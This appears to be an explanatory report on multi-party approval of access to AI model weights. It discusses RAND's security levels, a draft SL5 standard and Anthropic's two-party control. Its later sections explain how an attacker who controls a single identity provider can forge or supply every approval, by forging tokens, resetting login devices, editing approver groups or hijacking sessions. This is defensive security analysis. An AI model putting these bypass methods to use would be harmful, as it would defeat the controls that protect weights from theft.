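# Multi-party approval of access to AI model weights, with approvers verified by independent systems

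## Model weights, approval rules and identity providers

Multi-party approval of access to AI model weights prevents any one person from reading, copying or moving them alone. Someone who needs the weights files a request, and a computer system releases the weights, or the key that decrypts them, only after a set number of other people approve the request. Banks and armed forces have long used versions of this arrangement. An approval rule also needs a way to verify that the people who approved a request are really the people on the system's list. In many companies, a single login system verifies the identity of every approver.

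### Weights and why a stolen copy is permanent

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large mathematical functions. Training sets the adjustable numbers in these functions, which are called weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, focuses on weights because they condense the data, research and computing power that went into a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. It may be possible to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND estimated that producing output costs under half a cent per thousand word fragments.

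Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, and whoever has it can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Closing accounts and changing passwords only stops future access to the developer's own systems. An approval rule therefore has to work before the weights are released, since withdrawing an approval afterwards achieves very little. RAND knows of at least one permanent leak of a model that was then among the strongest in existence, and perhaps a second. The press reports it cites concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

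Model weights suit multi-party approval unusually well because they are files, and an approval system can control a file or a decryption key. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are in source code, documents and people's heads. People can reveal some of this knowledge in a short conversation, which an approval system cannot control.

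Reading, copying and moving weights are different operations. Reading weights means loading the numbers into a program's memory, which happens whenever anyone uses the model. When a customer types a question, a server that holds the weights does the calculation and returns only text, so the customer uses the model without having read access to the weights. A researcher who can open the weight files directly does have read access, and anyone who can read a whole file can usually make a copy of it. RAND observes that most uses do not need such free access, so a developer can put a copy-resistant interface in front of the weights.

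Copying creates a second set of weights that needs the same protection as the first, and RAND lists less secure extra copies among the ways attackers bypass a security system. Moving takes the weights across a boundary, for instance to another data center. Over a network, a move is a copy followed by a deletion, so if the deletion fails, two sets remain.

Encryption links the three operations to the approval system. Developers can encrypt the weights and put the decryption key in a separate key store, a service that stores keys and releases or uses them under set rules. A copy of the encrypted files is then useless without the key, so a company can guard one short key instead of terabytes of data. Once a program holds the decrypted weights, the approval rule no longer protects them and other defenses are needed.

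RAND also grades defenses by the attacker they can probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) is enough against amateurs. SL2 covers most professional attackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees, and SL4 covers most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups. SL5 covers most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes that attacker as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3.

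### Authentication, authorization and the quorum

Access to model weights depends on two decisions, authentication and authorization. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, defines authentication as "verifying the identity of a user or process" and authorization as "evaluating if a request from a specific authenticated party should be permitted". Authorization relies on the result of authentication, so even a flawless authorization rule will admit an intruder if the authentication step has wrongly identified them as someone with permission.

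Multi-party authorization is a rule of the second kind. It allows an operation only after two or more authorized people agree to it. The requester is the person or program that asks to perform the operation. An approver is a person whose agreement counts toward the required number. When that number is two, the rule is usually called dual authorization or two-person control. Organizations should write down whether the requester counts as one of the two, because if the requester does count, an attacker who has taken over the requester's account has only one more person to deceive or impersonate.

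Larger groups use a k-of-n quorum, in which any k of n named approvers must agree. Under a 2-of-5 rule, any of ten pairs could approve a request. The system has to count people, so one person who clicks twice still counts once. An attacker needs k approvals to get a release. Preventing a release requires keeping n − k + 1 approvers from agreeing, which is four people under 2-of-5 but three under 3-of-5. Raising k therefore makes theft harder but lets fewer absent or obstructive approvers block legitimate work.

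In computing, the principle behind such rules goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder. One of its eight design principles for protection mechanisms is separation of privilege, which holds that a mechanism that needs two keys to unlock is more robust and flexible than one that needs a single key. The tutorial credits Roger Needham with pointing out the principle's relevance to computers in 1973. It explains that once the mechanism is locked, the two keys can go to different programs, organizations or individuals, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose the information. Its examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

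The same paper mentions a user who wants a file to change only if two users agree. Ordinary file permissions of the time could not express this rule. Saltzer and Schroeder's solution was a protected subsystem, a set of programs that alone have direct access to the data and that outsiders can call only at fixed entry points. Current approval systems for weights work in much the same way. The component that finally releases or withholds the weights or their key is the enforcement point, and it can enforce a quorum only if there is no other way to get the weights or key it protects.

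NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, made two-person control a standard requirement in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. Control AC-3(2) requires an organization to enforce dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions it chooses. NIST gives insider threats as the reason, suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and cautions organizations to weigh the risk of delay where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Thiergart and colleagues apply the control to AI, especially to operations involving the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them.

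NIST's glossary defines *dual authorization* as requiring at least two authorized persons to be present and acting, each able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task at hand. Under this definition, an approver who cannot tell a proper request from an improper one does not really count. Barrett and colleagues write that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, and that the system has little value unless approvers can say no.

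Neither NIST text specifies how a system should verify that the two approvals came from the two people. AC-3(2) refers the reader to controls on backups and on wiping storage media, while authentication appears only among the many cross-references of the parent control, AC-3. This arrangement is reasonable in a general catalogue, but it allows an organization to satisfy the wording of the dual authorization control while leaving proof of identity to whatever login system it already has.

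### Identity providers, single sign-on and tokens

That login system is usually an identity provider, which checks who a user is and sends the result to other systems in a signed message called a token. A system that acts on the result is called a relying system. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, part of its digital identity guidelines, uses the term "relying party" for a relying system and "assertion" for a token.

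A token for an employee typically identifies the employee, the identity provider and the relying system it is meant for, and includes an expiry time. It may also carry attributes such as the employee's groups, which relying systems often use to decide what the employee may do. The identity provider signs all this with a private key, and the relying system uses the matching public key to detect forgeries and alterations. A valid signature proves that someone able to use the private key produced the token, but it does not independently prove that the employee was at a keyboard.

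As NIST describes it, a relying system trusts the identity provider to authenticate users and report their attributes accurately, rather than checking passwords or devices itself. Organizations accept this because it saves a great deal of work. Administrators can manage passwords and devices in one place, and when somebody leaves the company, they can close one account instead of one in each system.

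Single sign-on extends the convenience to users, who log in once at the identity provider to open many systems. It also leaves attackers fewer login methods to target, which is why RAND recommends it from SL1. Multi-party authorization first appears in RAND's list at SL3. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, so a company that works its way up will normally have single sign-on before it builds an approval system, and will naturally connect the new system to the existing login. NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs* notes that in practice many relying systems use only one identity provider and list it as the only one they accept.

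### An ordinary approval, step by step

Suppose a company requires approval from two of five named people, not counting the requester, before anyone may decrypt a model's weights on a new group of servers. Its approval service is a web application that collects requests and approvals, and its key store holds the decryption key. Engineers and approvers both log in through the company's identity provider.

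1. An engineer opens the approval service, which redirects her browser to the identity provider. She signs in, and the browser returns with a token. She then enters the model, the servers and her reason. The approval service relies on the identity provider for her name, and on her computer for the contents of the form.

2. The approval service looks up the five approvers and sends each of them a message with a link. If the list is a group in the staff directory, the service is relying on the directory, and so on every administrator who can add a member to that group. The approvers, for their part, rely on the email or chat system to deliver a genuine link.

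3. A colleague follows the link and arrives at the identity provider. He may have to enter a password and touch a security key, a small device holding a private key that signs only when its owner is present. If he has already signed in that morning, the identity provider may find his session still open and require nothing further. Either way it issues a token in his name. This step rests on the identity provider's own records: which security key belongs to which employee, and which sessions are live.

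4. The approval service checks the token's signature, its expiry time and its intended recipient, and matches the identifier to one of the five names. It has no contact with the colleague's security key. For the claim that he is the person now connected, it relies entirely on the identity provider.

5. The colleague reads the request on his screen and clicks "approve". His browser sends the click to the approval service as part of the session that the token opened. Here the service relies on his computer, both to have shown him the true request and to have sent the click only because he made it.

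6. The service records the approval in its database. A second colleague goes through the same steps, and with two different names against the request, the service marks it as approved. The count is now only as reliable as the service's software, its database and the administrators who can alter either.

7. The approval service instructs the key store to release the key for this model to these servers. The key store checks that the instruction came from the approval service and complies, and the servers decrypt the weights. The key store is the enforcement point, yet it has received nothing from either colleague. It relies on the approval service for the entire finding that two people agreed.

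An approver's verification path is everything the enforcement point relies on to conclude that the approver agreed. The first colleague's path includes the identity provider, the staff directory, his computer and the approval service. The second colleague's path is the same except for her own computer and security key. The two computers may not be fully separate either. Barrett et al. point out that approvers in large organizations often all use uniform, centrally managed workstations, and that an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several or all of them. A shared dependency is a system, device fleet or administrator that several verification paths rely on.

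Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimize any mechanism that all users depend on, a principle they called least common mechanism. This principle conflicts with separation of privilege once a company adopts single sign-on, because the quorum divides authority among several people while one identity provider verifies all of their identities. In the example, two colleagues may each have examined the request with care, but the approval service received only a pair of tokens that one system had signed with one key. The tokens therefore may not be two separate pieces of evidence that two people agreed.

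## Deciding which operations on weights need several approvers

Approvals take staff time, and people who must approve dozens of requests a day are likely to stop reading them, so a company has to choose which operations need several approvers. The strongest candidates are operations that could put a usable copy of the weights outside the company's control, since nobody can undo that. Changes to the system that guards the weights matter just as much, because they can let someone take a copy later without approval.

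RAND (2024) gives a starting list of operations that it treats as "sensitive interactions" from SL2 upward: direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. At SL2, one employee can carry out such an interaction alone, but must work from the company's internal network or through an encrypted connection to it. The employee must also touch a security key each time, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last touch. The company logs every interaction in a record that nobody can edit. One well-authenticated employee is probably enough at SL2 because RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that level covers.

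Requirements for a second person begin at SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders. The strictest rules are at SL5, and these are still targets. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft SL5 standard, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at leading AI developers also falls short of it. The draft is version 0.1, from March 2026, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

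| Operation | RAND | Thiergart and colleagues (SL5 draft) | For several approvers | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading raw weights | SL3: only on an isolated network, for at most 50 people, after a security review | Dual authorization for "weight operations", with at least one top-tier custodian | Anyone who can read the whole file can usually copy it | Some researchers need access many times a day |
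| Running code next to the weights | SL3: reviewed interfaces, or a cap on output and at most 100 people | Only tested and signed code | Code can send the weights out in small pieces | Approving every run would stop most research |
| Making a full copy | SL3: several people, including a senior executive, approve each instance; at most 20 people can copy | Dual authorization, as for reading | Rare, deliberate and irreversible if the copy escapes | Serving software copies weights to new servers automatically |
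| Moving a copy to another site | SL3: same rule as copying; SL5: several people approve anything that leaves the isolated network | Dual authorization; encrypted physical media for large transfers | The weights leave the place that protects them | Training across several sites needs frequent transfers |
| Changing the code or settings that guard the weights | SL3: at least two people approve sensitive code; SL4: a delay of at least 24 hours for interface code | Testing and signing of code; the company chooses which commands need two people | One change can disable every other safeguard | Urgent security fixes take longer |
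| Changing the approver list | No separate rule | No separate rule | Whoever controls the list can create a quorum | Companies must replace absent or departing approvers |

### Reading weights and running code next to them

At SL3, RAND rules out ordinary read access even for authorized staff. People who work with the weights have to use one of three restricted arrangements, and the company can use different ones for different copies:

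- The security team reviews an interface and certifies that it would be hard to use for extracting the weights. For fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, researchers could send inputs to the model and receive the results of its final layer, while a second interface handles the calculations that training needs.
- Researchers run any code they like on a protected server that limits how much data comes out. RAND suggests a total of less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.
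- Researchers use the weights freely on a computer or network with no outside connections, and security staff make sure that nobody carries storage devices in or out.

RAND allows at most 100 people to use the server with limited output, 50 to use the isolated network with direct access, and 20 to have the ability to make copies. These caps limit who can request an operation, and an approval rule further limits what each of those people can do. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut would be unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that copy-resistant interfaces can ease the conflict.

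RAND does not set a number of approvers for an individual research session. It requires security staff to review any sensitive action before it happens, which it admits may cause a significant delay, and it allows nobody permanent access. A company could satisfy these requirements with one reviewer, who would be the only approver even if the researcher is a different person.

RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly output quota of 1 GB, with perhaps 50 such accounts. Together, these accounts could take out 600 GB a year, which is 60 percent of a one-terabyte model and far above the suggested 1 percent. RAND also advises companies to assume that the useful size of a model is at least ten times smaller than its size in memory, because a thief can compress the weights or may need only some of them. On that assumption, one dishonest researcher would need more than eight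 years to take a one-terabyte model, but an attacker with all 50 accounts would need two months. The quotas therefore work much better against one person than against someone who controls the login system behind all the accounts. A company that uses quotas should also cap total output and require several approvers to raise either limit.

Thiergart and colleagues go further and require dual authorization for weight operations. At least one of the two people must be a custodian, a staff member at the highest of five sensitivity levels. The company interviews custodians and their references, screens them again every 13 months and intensively monitors their use of the protected systems. The draft still does not let a custodian act alone, partly because private companies cannot vet their staff as thoroughly as governments can. A company may enforce the rule with cryptography that gives no single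 person the whole secret, or with approval software like the service described earlier.

The draft does not define "weight operations", so each company decides which commands need two people. One company could require two people for every reading session and another only for copies, and both could say they follow the draft. The custodian rule also has drawbacks for a company with only a few custodians, because they will have to take part in every request and an attacker will know that the request needs one of their accounts.

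Approving each reading session is reasonable when sessions are rare, but much harder for research into how a model works internally, where a researcher may look at different parts of the weights all day. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for this kind of research, give full access to the weights and so fail its SL3 rules. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding in the weight enclaves, the isolated parts of the network that hold the most sensitive models. Researchers there must finish testing their code and have it signed before running it. For companies below SL5, a workable compromise is to have several people approve a session for a named person, model and purpose, with an expiry time and a limit on output. The researcher can then work without interruption, and the approvers receive few enough requests that they have time to read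 them.

### Serving the model to customers

When a company serves a model to customers, its servers read the weights constantly, and no person could approve each read. The company can instead approve the serving program once and make sure that the servers run only that program. The proposals contain the parts of such a process:

1. The security team reviews the program and checks that customers can only send in text and receive the model's output. RAND accepts such a service as a permitted interface at SL3.
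2. At least two people approve the code, since it is code that can access the weights.
3. The company signs the approved version. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips in a weight enclave to check the signature before they run any code.
4. The servers decrypt the weights inside a protected area of the chip. At SL4, RAND wants this area to run only code that the company has specified, audited and signed in advance, and to output nothing except the model's response.
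5. The company keeps checking that the program has not changed. At SL3, RAND recommends frequent comparison with a read-only reference copy of all software that affects the security of the weights.

Once the program that uses the weights has been approved, customers' questions need no human approval, but each new version of the program does. The approval also has to cover where the program may run. Otherwise an attacker could start the approved program on a server they control and try to read the weights from the server's memory.

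Reviewers have to consider what someone could do by using the program many times. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight. One call reveals almost nothing, but calling it for every position in the file reveals the whole model. An engineer can also extract weights from a program that accepts any loss function, the formula that measures a model's error during training, and returns the result. Thiergart and colleagues describe a related problem in which an attacker combines operations that are harmless alone, and they write that current systems have no mechanism to prevent this. One possible solution is to have the chip's built-in software check that operations run in an approved order. Another is to bundle operations into larger units and verify that neither the units nor combinations of them can leak data.

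Because reviewers can miss such a flaw, both proposals also limit how much data can leave. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to cap total output at a set share of the weights' size, such as 5 percent per year. Thiergart and colleagues require a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth for every weight enclave. These limits do not depend on anyone's identity, so they still work against an attacker who has obtained every approval, unless those approvals let the attacker change the limits.

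Approving the serving program does not control who may use the model. In a case at the AI company Anthropic, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using models over the internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Their route stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights. An approval rule for access to weights would not have stopped them, because they only used the models through an interface that needs no approval for each request.

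### Copying and moving

RAND's strictest approval rule at SL3 covers deliberate copies of the full weights, for instance to set up a new data center or duplicate a model that customers use. Multiple people must approve each instance, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a number of copies that the company sets in advance, and all of them must stay within its access control system. The company also monitors and records the copying. RAND does not define "multiple," so a company could choose to require only two approvers.

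The rule suits deliberate copying because such copying is rare, the request is easy to understand, and a delay of a few hours seldom matters when a company is opening a data center. RAND's SL3 also requires the company to keep weights in a small number of central locations, where researchers cannot make another copy on their own. At SL2, untracked copies may exist on the company's network as long as they meet the same security requirements. Requiring approval for new copies would provide little protection there, because an attacker could look for an untracked copy instead.

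Automatic copying is more difficult because serving software loads the weights onto more servers when demand rises, and each server then holds another copy. One solution is RAND's fixed number of copies. Approvers could, for example, allow up to 200 servers in one named data center to hold the model. The software could add and remove servers within that limit, but it would need a new approval for the 201st server or for any server elsewhere. The enforcement point must count the copies, because if the software counted its own, an attacker who took it over could exceed the limit.

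An executive approver brings an overview of the business and clear responsibility for the decision. But executives are busy and often travel, and assistants may handle their accounts. The other approvers may also work for the executive and find it hard to refuse a request the executive supports. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Under that threat model, a company can require an executive's approval to copy the weights but should not let the executive choose the other approvers or override their refusal.

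Moving weights to another data center falls under the same SL3 rule, because it begins with a copy. RAND's SL5 requires approval for everything that leaves the isolated network, including USB devices, hard drives and paper documents. Several people must review and approve each removal, and removals should be rare. No more than 50 GB in total may leave per month, and no storage device may hold more than a hundredth of the full weights. The weights themselves may leave only inside a tamper-resistant device that can run the model but cannot output its weights. It makes sense to require approval even for small removals, since 50 GB a month adds up to 600 GB a year, more than half of a one-terabyte model.

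Thiergart and colleagues deliberately make moving weights slow. Each weight enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Any transfer above the limit on outgoing bandwidth must travel on encrypted physical media. Two people can supervise a shipment of disks much more easily than a network transfer, but the restrictions may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The draft speculates that sites could exchange their training updates by disk once a day. If each shipment needed a custodian and a second approver, they would approve about 365 nearly identical requests a year, and that kind of routine makes approvers careless.

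Some of the higher-level rules require people to be physically present. RAND's SL4 calls for guards and digital systems to prevent any one or two people from physically reaching the protected equipment without further approval or validation. At SL5, nobody may interact with the system without another trusted, authorized person. Thiergart and colleagues similarly require two authorized people to be present at all times in the rooms that give access to the protected network. Two colleagues who know each other can recognize each other in person without an identity provider. A remote attacker who has taken over the login system therefore still has to get past them, unless the same system also controls the doors and the equipment accepts commands from outside the room.

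### Changing the code, settings and approver list

Someone who can change the software that guards the weights can remove the need for approval. RAND's SL3 therefore requires at least two people to approve updates to sensitive code, and treats preventing bypasses as critical. It lists three kinds of bypass: a feature that forces a change through, direct access to the files without the standard tools, and vulnerabilities that let someone skip approval. A company should check for all three. Code review tools, for example, often let administrators override the rules.

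RAND's SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the weight interface code and approving and submitting it. The delay is meant to stop an attacker with access to several employees' devices from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight, before other employees can notice and block it. This is the closest RAND comes to planning for an attacker who can supply all the approvals for a change.

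If an attacker can produce any number of false approvals, requiring five is no better than requiring two, but a delay gives real people a chance to step in. The delay works only if they are told about the change through a channel the attacker cannot cut off, and if someone is responsible for checking it. A company should also make sure that if someone blocks the change, the attacker cannot lift the block with the approvals they already have.

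RAND applies the delay only to interface code. The same reasoning supports delaying full copies and moves to new sites, where waiting a day usually does little harm. Delaying security fixes is riskier, but RAND's SL3 allows companies up to seven days to install critical updates on production systems, so a 24-hour delay fits within that limit. A company could also exempt changes that only reduce access, such as switching off an interface, so that staff can respond to an attack at once.

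The proposals are weaker on settings. RAND counts configuration files that affect security as sensitive and requires a security review before anyone changes them, but its requirement for two approvers refers to updates to sensitive code. A company could decide that its approver list is not code and let a single administrator add names to it, while still requiring two people for every software update. That administrator could add two accounts and use them to approve any request, so the quorum would be only as secure as the administrator's account.

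Changing the approver list should need at least as many approvals as the most sensitive operation the list controls. The same applies to changing the quorum size, the output limits, the list of programs that may receive the decryption key, and the identity providers that the approval service accepts. An attacker who controls any of these settings can get around the approval rule without having to compromise the approvers one by one.

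Strict protection of the list makes it harder to replace people. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the company can no longer approve new members once three of the five have left or lost their credentials. RAND accepts this kind of risk for keys in SL5, which allows no alternative way to recover a key that protects the weights, so losing the key means losing the data permanently. Most companies will want a larger pool of approvers and a prepared recovery procedure, which also needs protection.

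### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a working approval system at a leading developer. Anthropic introduced the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is separate from RAND's SL3, although both are meant to stop capable criminal groups.

Under two-party control, an employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key and justify the access. A second person must then authorize it when it is requested. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic expects this to make an attacker who has taken over one account less likely to reach the weights. It also leaves Anthropic's security staff fewer periods of access to monitor. When it announced the protections, Anthropic described two-party authorization as an established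 practice at other security-conscious organizations and as one of more than 100 security controls.

The system handles reading sessions fairly well. Authorization at the time of the request is better than a standing permission because the second person can consider the current reason for access. The permission expires automatically, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it. The rule is less demanding than RAND's rule for full copies, which requires an executive's approval and a fixed number of copies. Anthropic does not describe a separate rule for copying.

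Anthropic also placed some attackers outside the scope of ASL-3, including sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as people who already have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. This includes every employee who may file a request under two-party control. The second person may well stop a dishonest requester, but Anthropic did not promise protection against one. It also wrote that it was still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls. An outside assessor would want to know whether any of these exceptions let one person reach the weights alone.

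For code, Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes in the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and particular teams are responsible for critical parts. Anthropic uses its Claude models to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to speed up the review of minor updates to changes that people have already approved. Such updates need attention because an attacker could get a harmless change approved and then alter it slightly before it takes effect. An AI review can help find such an alteration, but it should not count as one of the two approvals, because RAND's rule specifies two people.

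Other companies that host Anthropic's models have to use equivalent controls, including code review by several people and approval of access for model deployments. RAND's SL3 is stricter on this point and does not allow any third-party service to access the weights.

Two-party control appears to have remained in force. Thezvi reports that the 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy keeps the ASL-3 protections, which include two-party control, for all its models. The new policy also requires security against insider threats and refers to RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. If Anthropic means the whole SL4 benchmark, it is also recommending the 24-hour delay for interface code.

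Companies can also commit to a level of security without committing to an approval rule. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote its framework as a set of commitments by a developer. The August 2025 version includes encryption of unreleased weights and limits on unmonitored internal access. An earlier version asked for security that meets at least RAND's SL3 goals. These goals name the attackers a system should stop. RAND distinguishes them from its lists of measures, which it says are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer could therefore promise to meet the SL3 goals and argue that it can do so without executive approval of copies. Regulators and customers who want an approval rule should ask for it explicitly and name the operations it covers.

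### Whether approvers need separate verification

None of these proposals requires a company to verify approvers through separate systems. RAND recommends single sign-on at SL1 and every higher level, and its approval rules, which begin at SL3, do not exempt approvers from it. A company could follow all of RAND's approval rules and still use one identity provider to verify the requester, the executive and every other approver.

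RAND's examples of past attacks include the breach of an identity provider, and at SL3 it wants outside testers to pay special attention to the authentication system for the weights. It also considers more investment in in-house authentication technology worthwhile for companies at SL3 and above, as long as they build on established systems. Separate verification would fit this advice, but RAND does not ask for it.

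The SL5 draft has a similar gap, for a different reason. Its section on identification and authentication contains one control, which requires AI chips in weight enclaves to prove their identity and the state of their software before they exchange sensitive data. Thiergart and colleagues left out most ordinary controls because the complete standard will build on Impact Level 6, a US Department of Defense security baseline, so the short section doesn't suggest that they consider the identity of human approvers unimportant. Still, the draft specifies how a chip should prove its identity in much more detail than how a custodian should.

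Elsewhere in the draft, Thiergart and colleagues require every network connection between buildings to have at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. If one supplier's product has a flaw, the other device still protects the traffic. The draft applies this diversity requirement only to encryption devices, but it would suit approvers well too. Two approvers who log in through one identity provider resemble two encryption devices from the same supplier, since one flaw may defeat both.

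Anthropic does not say whether independent systems verify the two people involved in granting access. It requires the employee who requests access to use a physical security key, but does not explain how the second person proves their identity. It also lists hardware keys and single sign-on among its general access controls, so both people may well use the same login system. Anthropic says two-party control is meant to limit the damage from the loss of one account, which is a smaller problem than the loss of the system that manages all accounts.

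RAND's rule on independent security layers offers the best basis for requiring separate verification, though the rule does not strictly require it. RAND defines these as layers that should each remain secure even if all the others fail completely. It asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testers have to examine each layer separately, and the failure of one counts as a failure of the whole system's security. An approval system that relies on the company's login system fails when the login system does, so the two cannot count as separate layers. But the company could leave the approval system as it is and reach the required number with other defenses, such as a hardware limit on output.

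A company can itself add the missing requirement that no single system, group of similar devices or administrator be able to supply all the approvals an operation needs. Google's engineers have described approvals from a separate device as one way to work toward this. The requirement is most valuable for making full copies of the weights, moving them to other sites, and changing the code, settings or approver list that protect them. These operations are rare enough that an extra login step adds little work, and a false approval for any of them could expose the entire model. The ordinary login system may be acceptable for short research sessions with a strict limit on output, if the limit also applies to all accounts combined.

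## How one compromised identity provider can supply every approval

To release the weights in the earlier 2-of-5 example, an attacker needs the identities of a requester and two approvers. All three people prove who they are to the same identity provider, so an attacker who controls the provider can supply all three identities without deceiving the people or stealing their accounts one by one.

An identity provider signs tokens, records which login devices belong to whom, keeps lists of groups, and holds sessions open so that people don't have to log in repeatedly. Control of any one of these functions can be enough for an attacker to satisfy a quorum. In each case, the approval service sends the key store, which is the enforcement point, the same instruction it would send after a proper approval. The table shows how the cases differ.

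| What the attacker controls | What reaches the approval service | What the real approvers notice | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key that signs tokens | Valid tokens in the names of real approvers | Nothing when the attacker logs in | A login at the approval service with no matching login at the identity provider |
| Approvers' login devices | Valid tokens after real logins, with the attacker's device | After a reset, their own device stops working; after an addition, perhaps nothing | A record of the device change and of who made it |
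| Membership of the approver group | Valid tokens for accounts that are on the list | Nothing, unless they look at the list or the names on a request | A record of the group change, under an administrator's name |
| Live sessions | Clicks from a session that a real approver opened | Usually nothing | Activity from an unfamiliar place with no login there |

The approval service may also send approvers its usual notice of a new request. The notice could alert them to the attack, but only if it arrives through a channel the attacker doesn't control and they read it in time.

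Attackers have used versions of these methods in several documented incidents, mostly to get into email and administrator accounts. None of the incidents below involved an approval system for model weights, but the methods would also apply to one that uses single sign-on, because it accepts the same tokens and sessions as any other system that relies on the identity provider.

### Forging tokens with the signing key

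Someone who copies the identity provider's private key can sign tokens on another machine in any employee's name. The approval service checks each token's signature, expiry time and recipient, and finds all three correct. The attacker can therefore forge five approvals with hardly more effort than two.

Attackers forged tokens in the SolarWinds campaign, which became public in December 2020. They had hidden malicious code in Orion, SolarWinds' network management product. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had used the affected versions (Redmondmag, 2021). Microsoft notified more than 40 customers whom the attackers had singled out, about 80 percent of them in the United States. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

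*Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes how the attackers inside the victims' networks moved from ordinary user access to administrator rights and reached the signing function of the organization's own login server. They could then forge tokens that cloud services accepted without checking them against the identity provider. Microsoft told victims that a stolen signing certificate lets an attacker impersonate any existing user, including the most privileged. The forged tokens work on any vendor's system that accepts the certificate.

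The US National Security Agency's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) says the security of single sign-on "directly depends on trust in the on-premises components" that authenticate users and sign tokens. The agency did not regard this dependence as a design flaw. The advisory also describes attackers who created their own keys or set up a fake single sign-on system instead of stealing a key. Likewise, an attacker who can add a provider to the list an approval service accepts can use their own provider to vouch for every approver.

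A forged token leaves a trace because the system that accepts it records a login that the identity provider never handled and has no record of. CISA recommends searching for such mismatches, which requires an organization to have kept both sets of records. Microsoft's standard licenses stored audit logs for 90 days and its more expensive ones for a year, and upgrading after an attack did not restore older records. Microsoft warned that organizations may overlook forged tokens because they are signed with a legitimate certificate.

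A company that rents its identity provider can also lose control of its accounts if an attacker obtains the provider's signing key. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the official US account of such a case. The Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, found that in May and June 2023 a hacking group called Storm-0558, which it linked to China, forged tokens with a Microsoft signing key from 2016. The group used them to enter the email accounts of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

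The stolen key was for consumer accounts and should not have given access to any organization's email. But the software that checked tokens did not properly distinguish consumer keys from business keys, so the key gave access to essentially any account on Microsoft's email service. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. That year it stopped replacing consumer keys by hand, after the process contributed to a major outage, and it had no automatic warning for keys that were too old.

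The State Department, a Microsoft customer, raised the first alert. Its security team had written a rule to detect unusual access to mailboxes, using a log that only buyers of a premium license could see. Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or broken into devices, and took ten days to discover that the tokens had not come from its own identity system. It then examined 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, but still did not know how or when the key had been stolen when the Board finished its review in March 2024.

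The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also pointed out that Storm-0558 could have used the key on other applications whose software failed to check tokens properly. Developers of an approval service could make the same mistake, so they should test whether the service rejects a validly signed token from the wrong issuer.

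Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, but an attacker with forged approvals would need the decryption key only once, perhaps for a few minutes. Comparing logs can reveal the forgery afterwards, but by then the attacker may have a permanent copy of the weights.

### Resetting or adding login devices

People lose phones and break security keys, so every identity provider needs a way to replace them. Usually an administrator or the IT service desk removes the old device and lets the employee register a new one. An attacker who controls this procedure can register a device to an approver's account and then log in normally. The identity provider issues a genuine token and records the login, so comparing tokens with login records, which exposes forged tokens, does not detect this attack.

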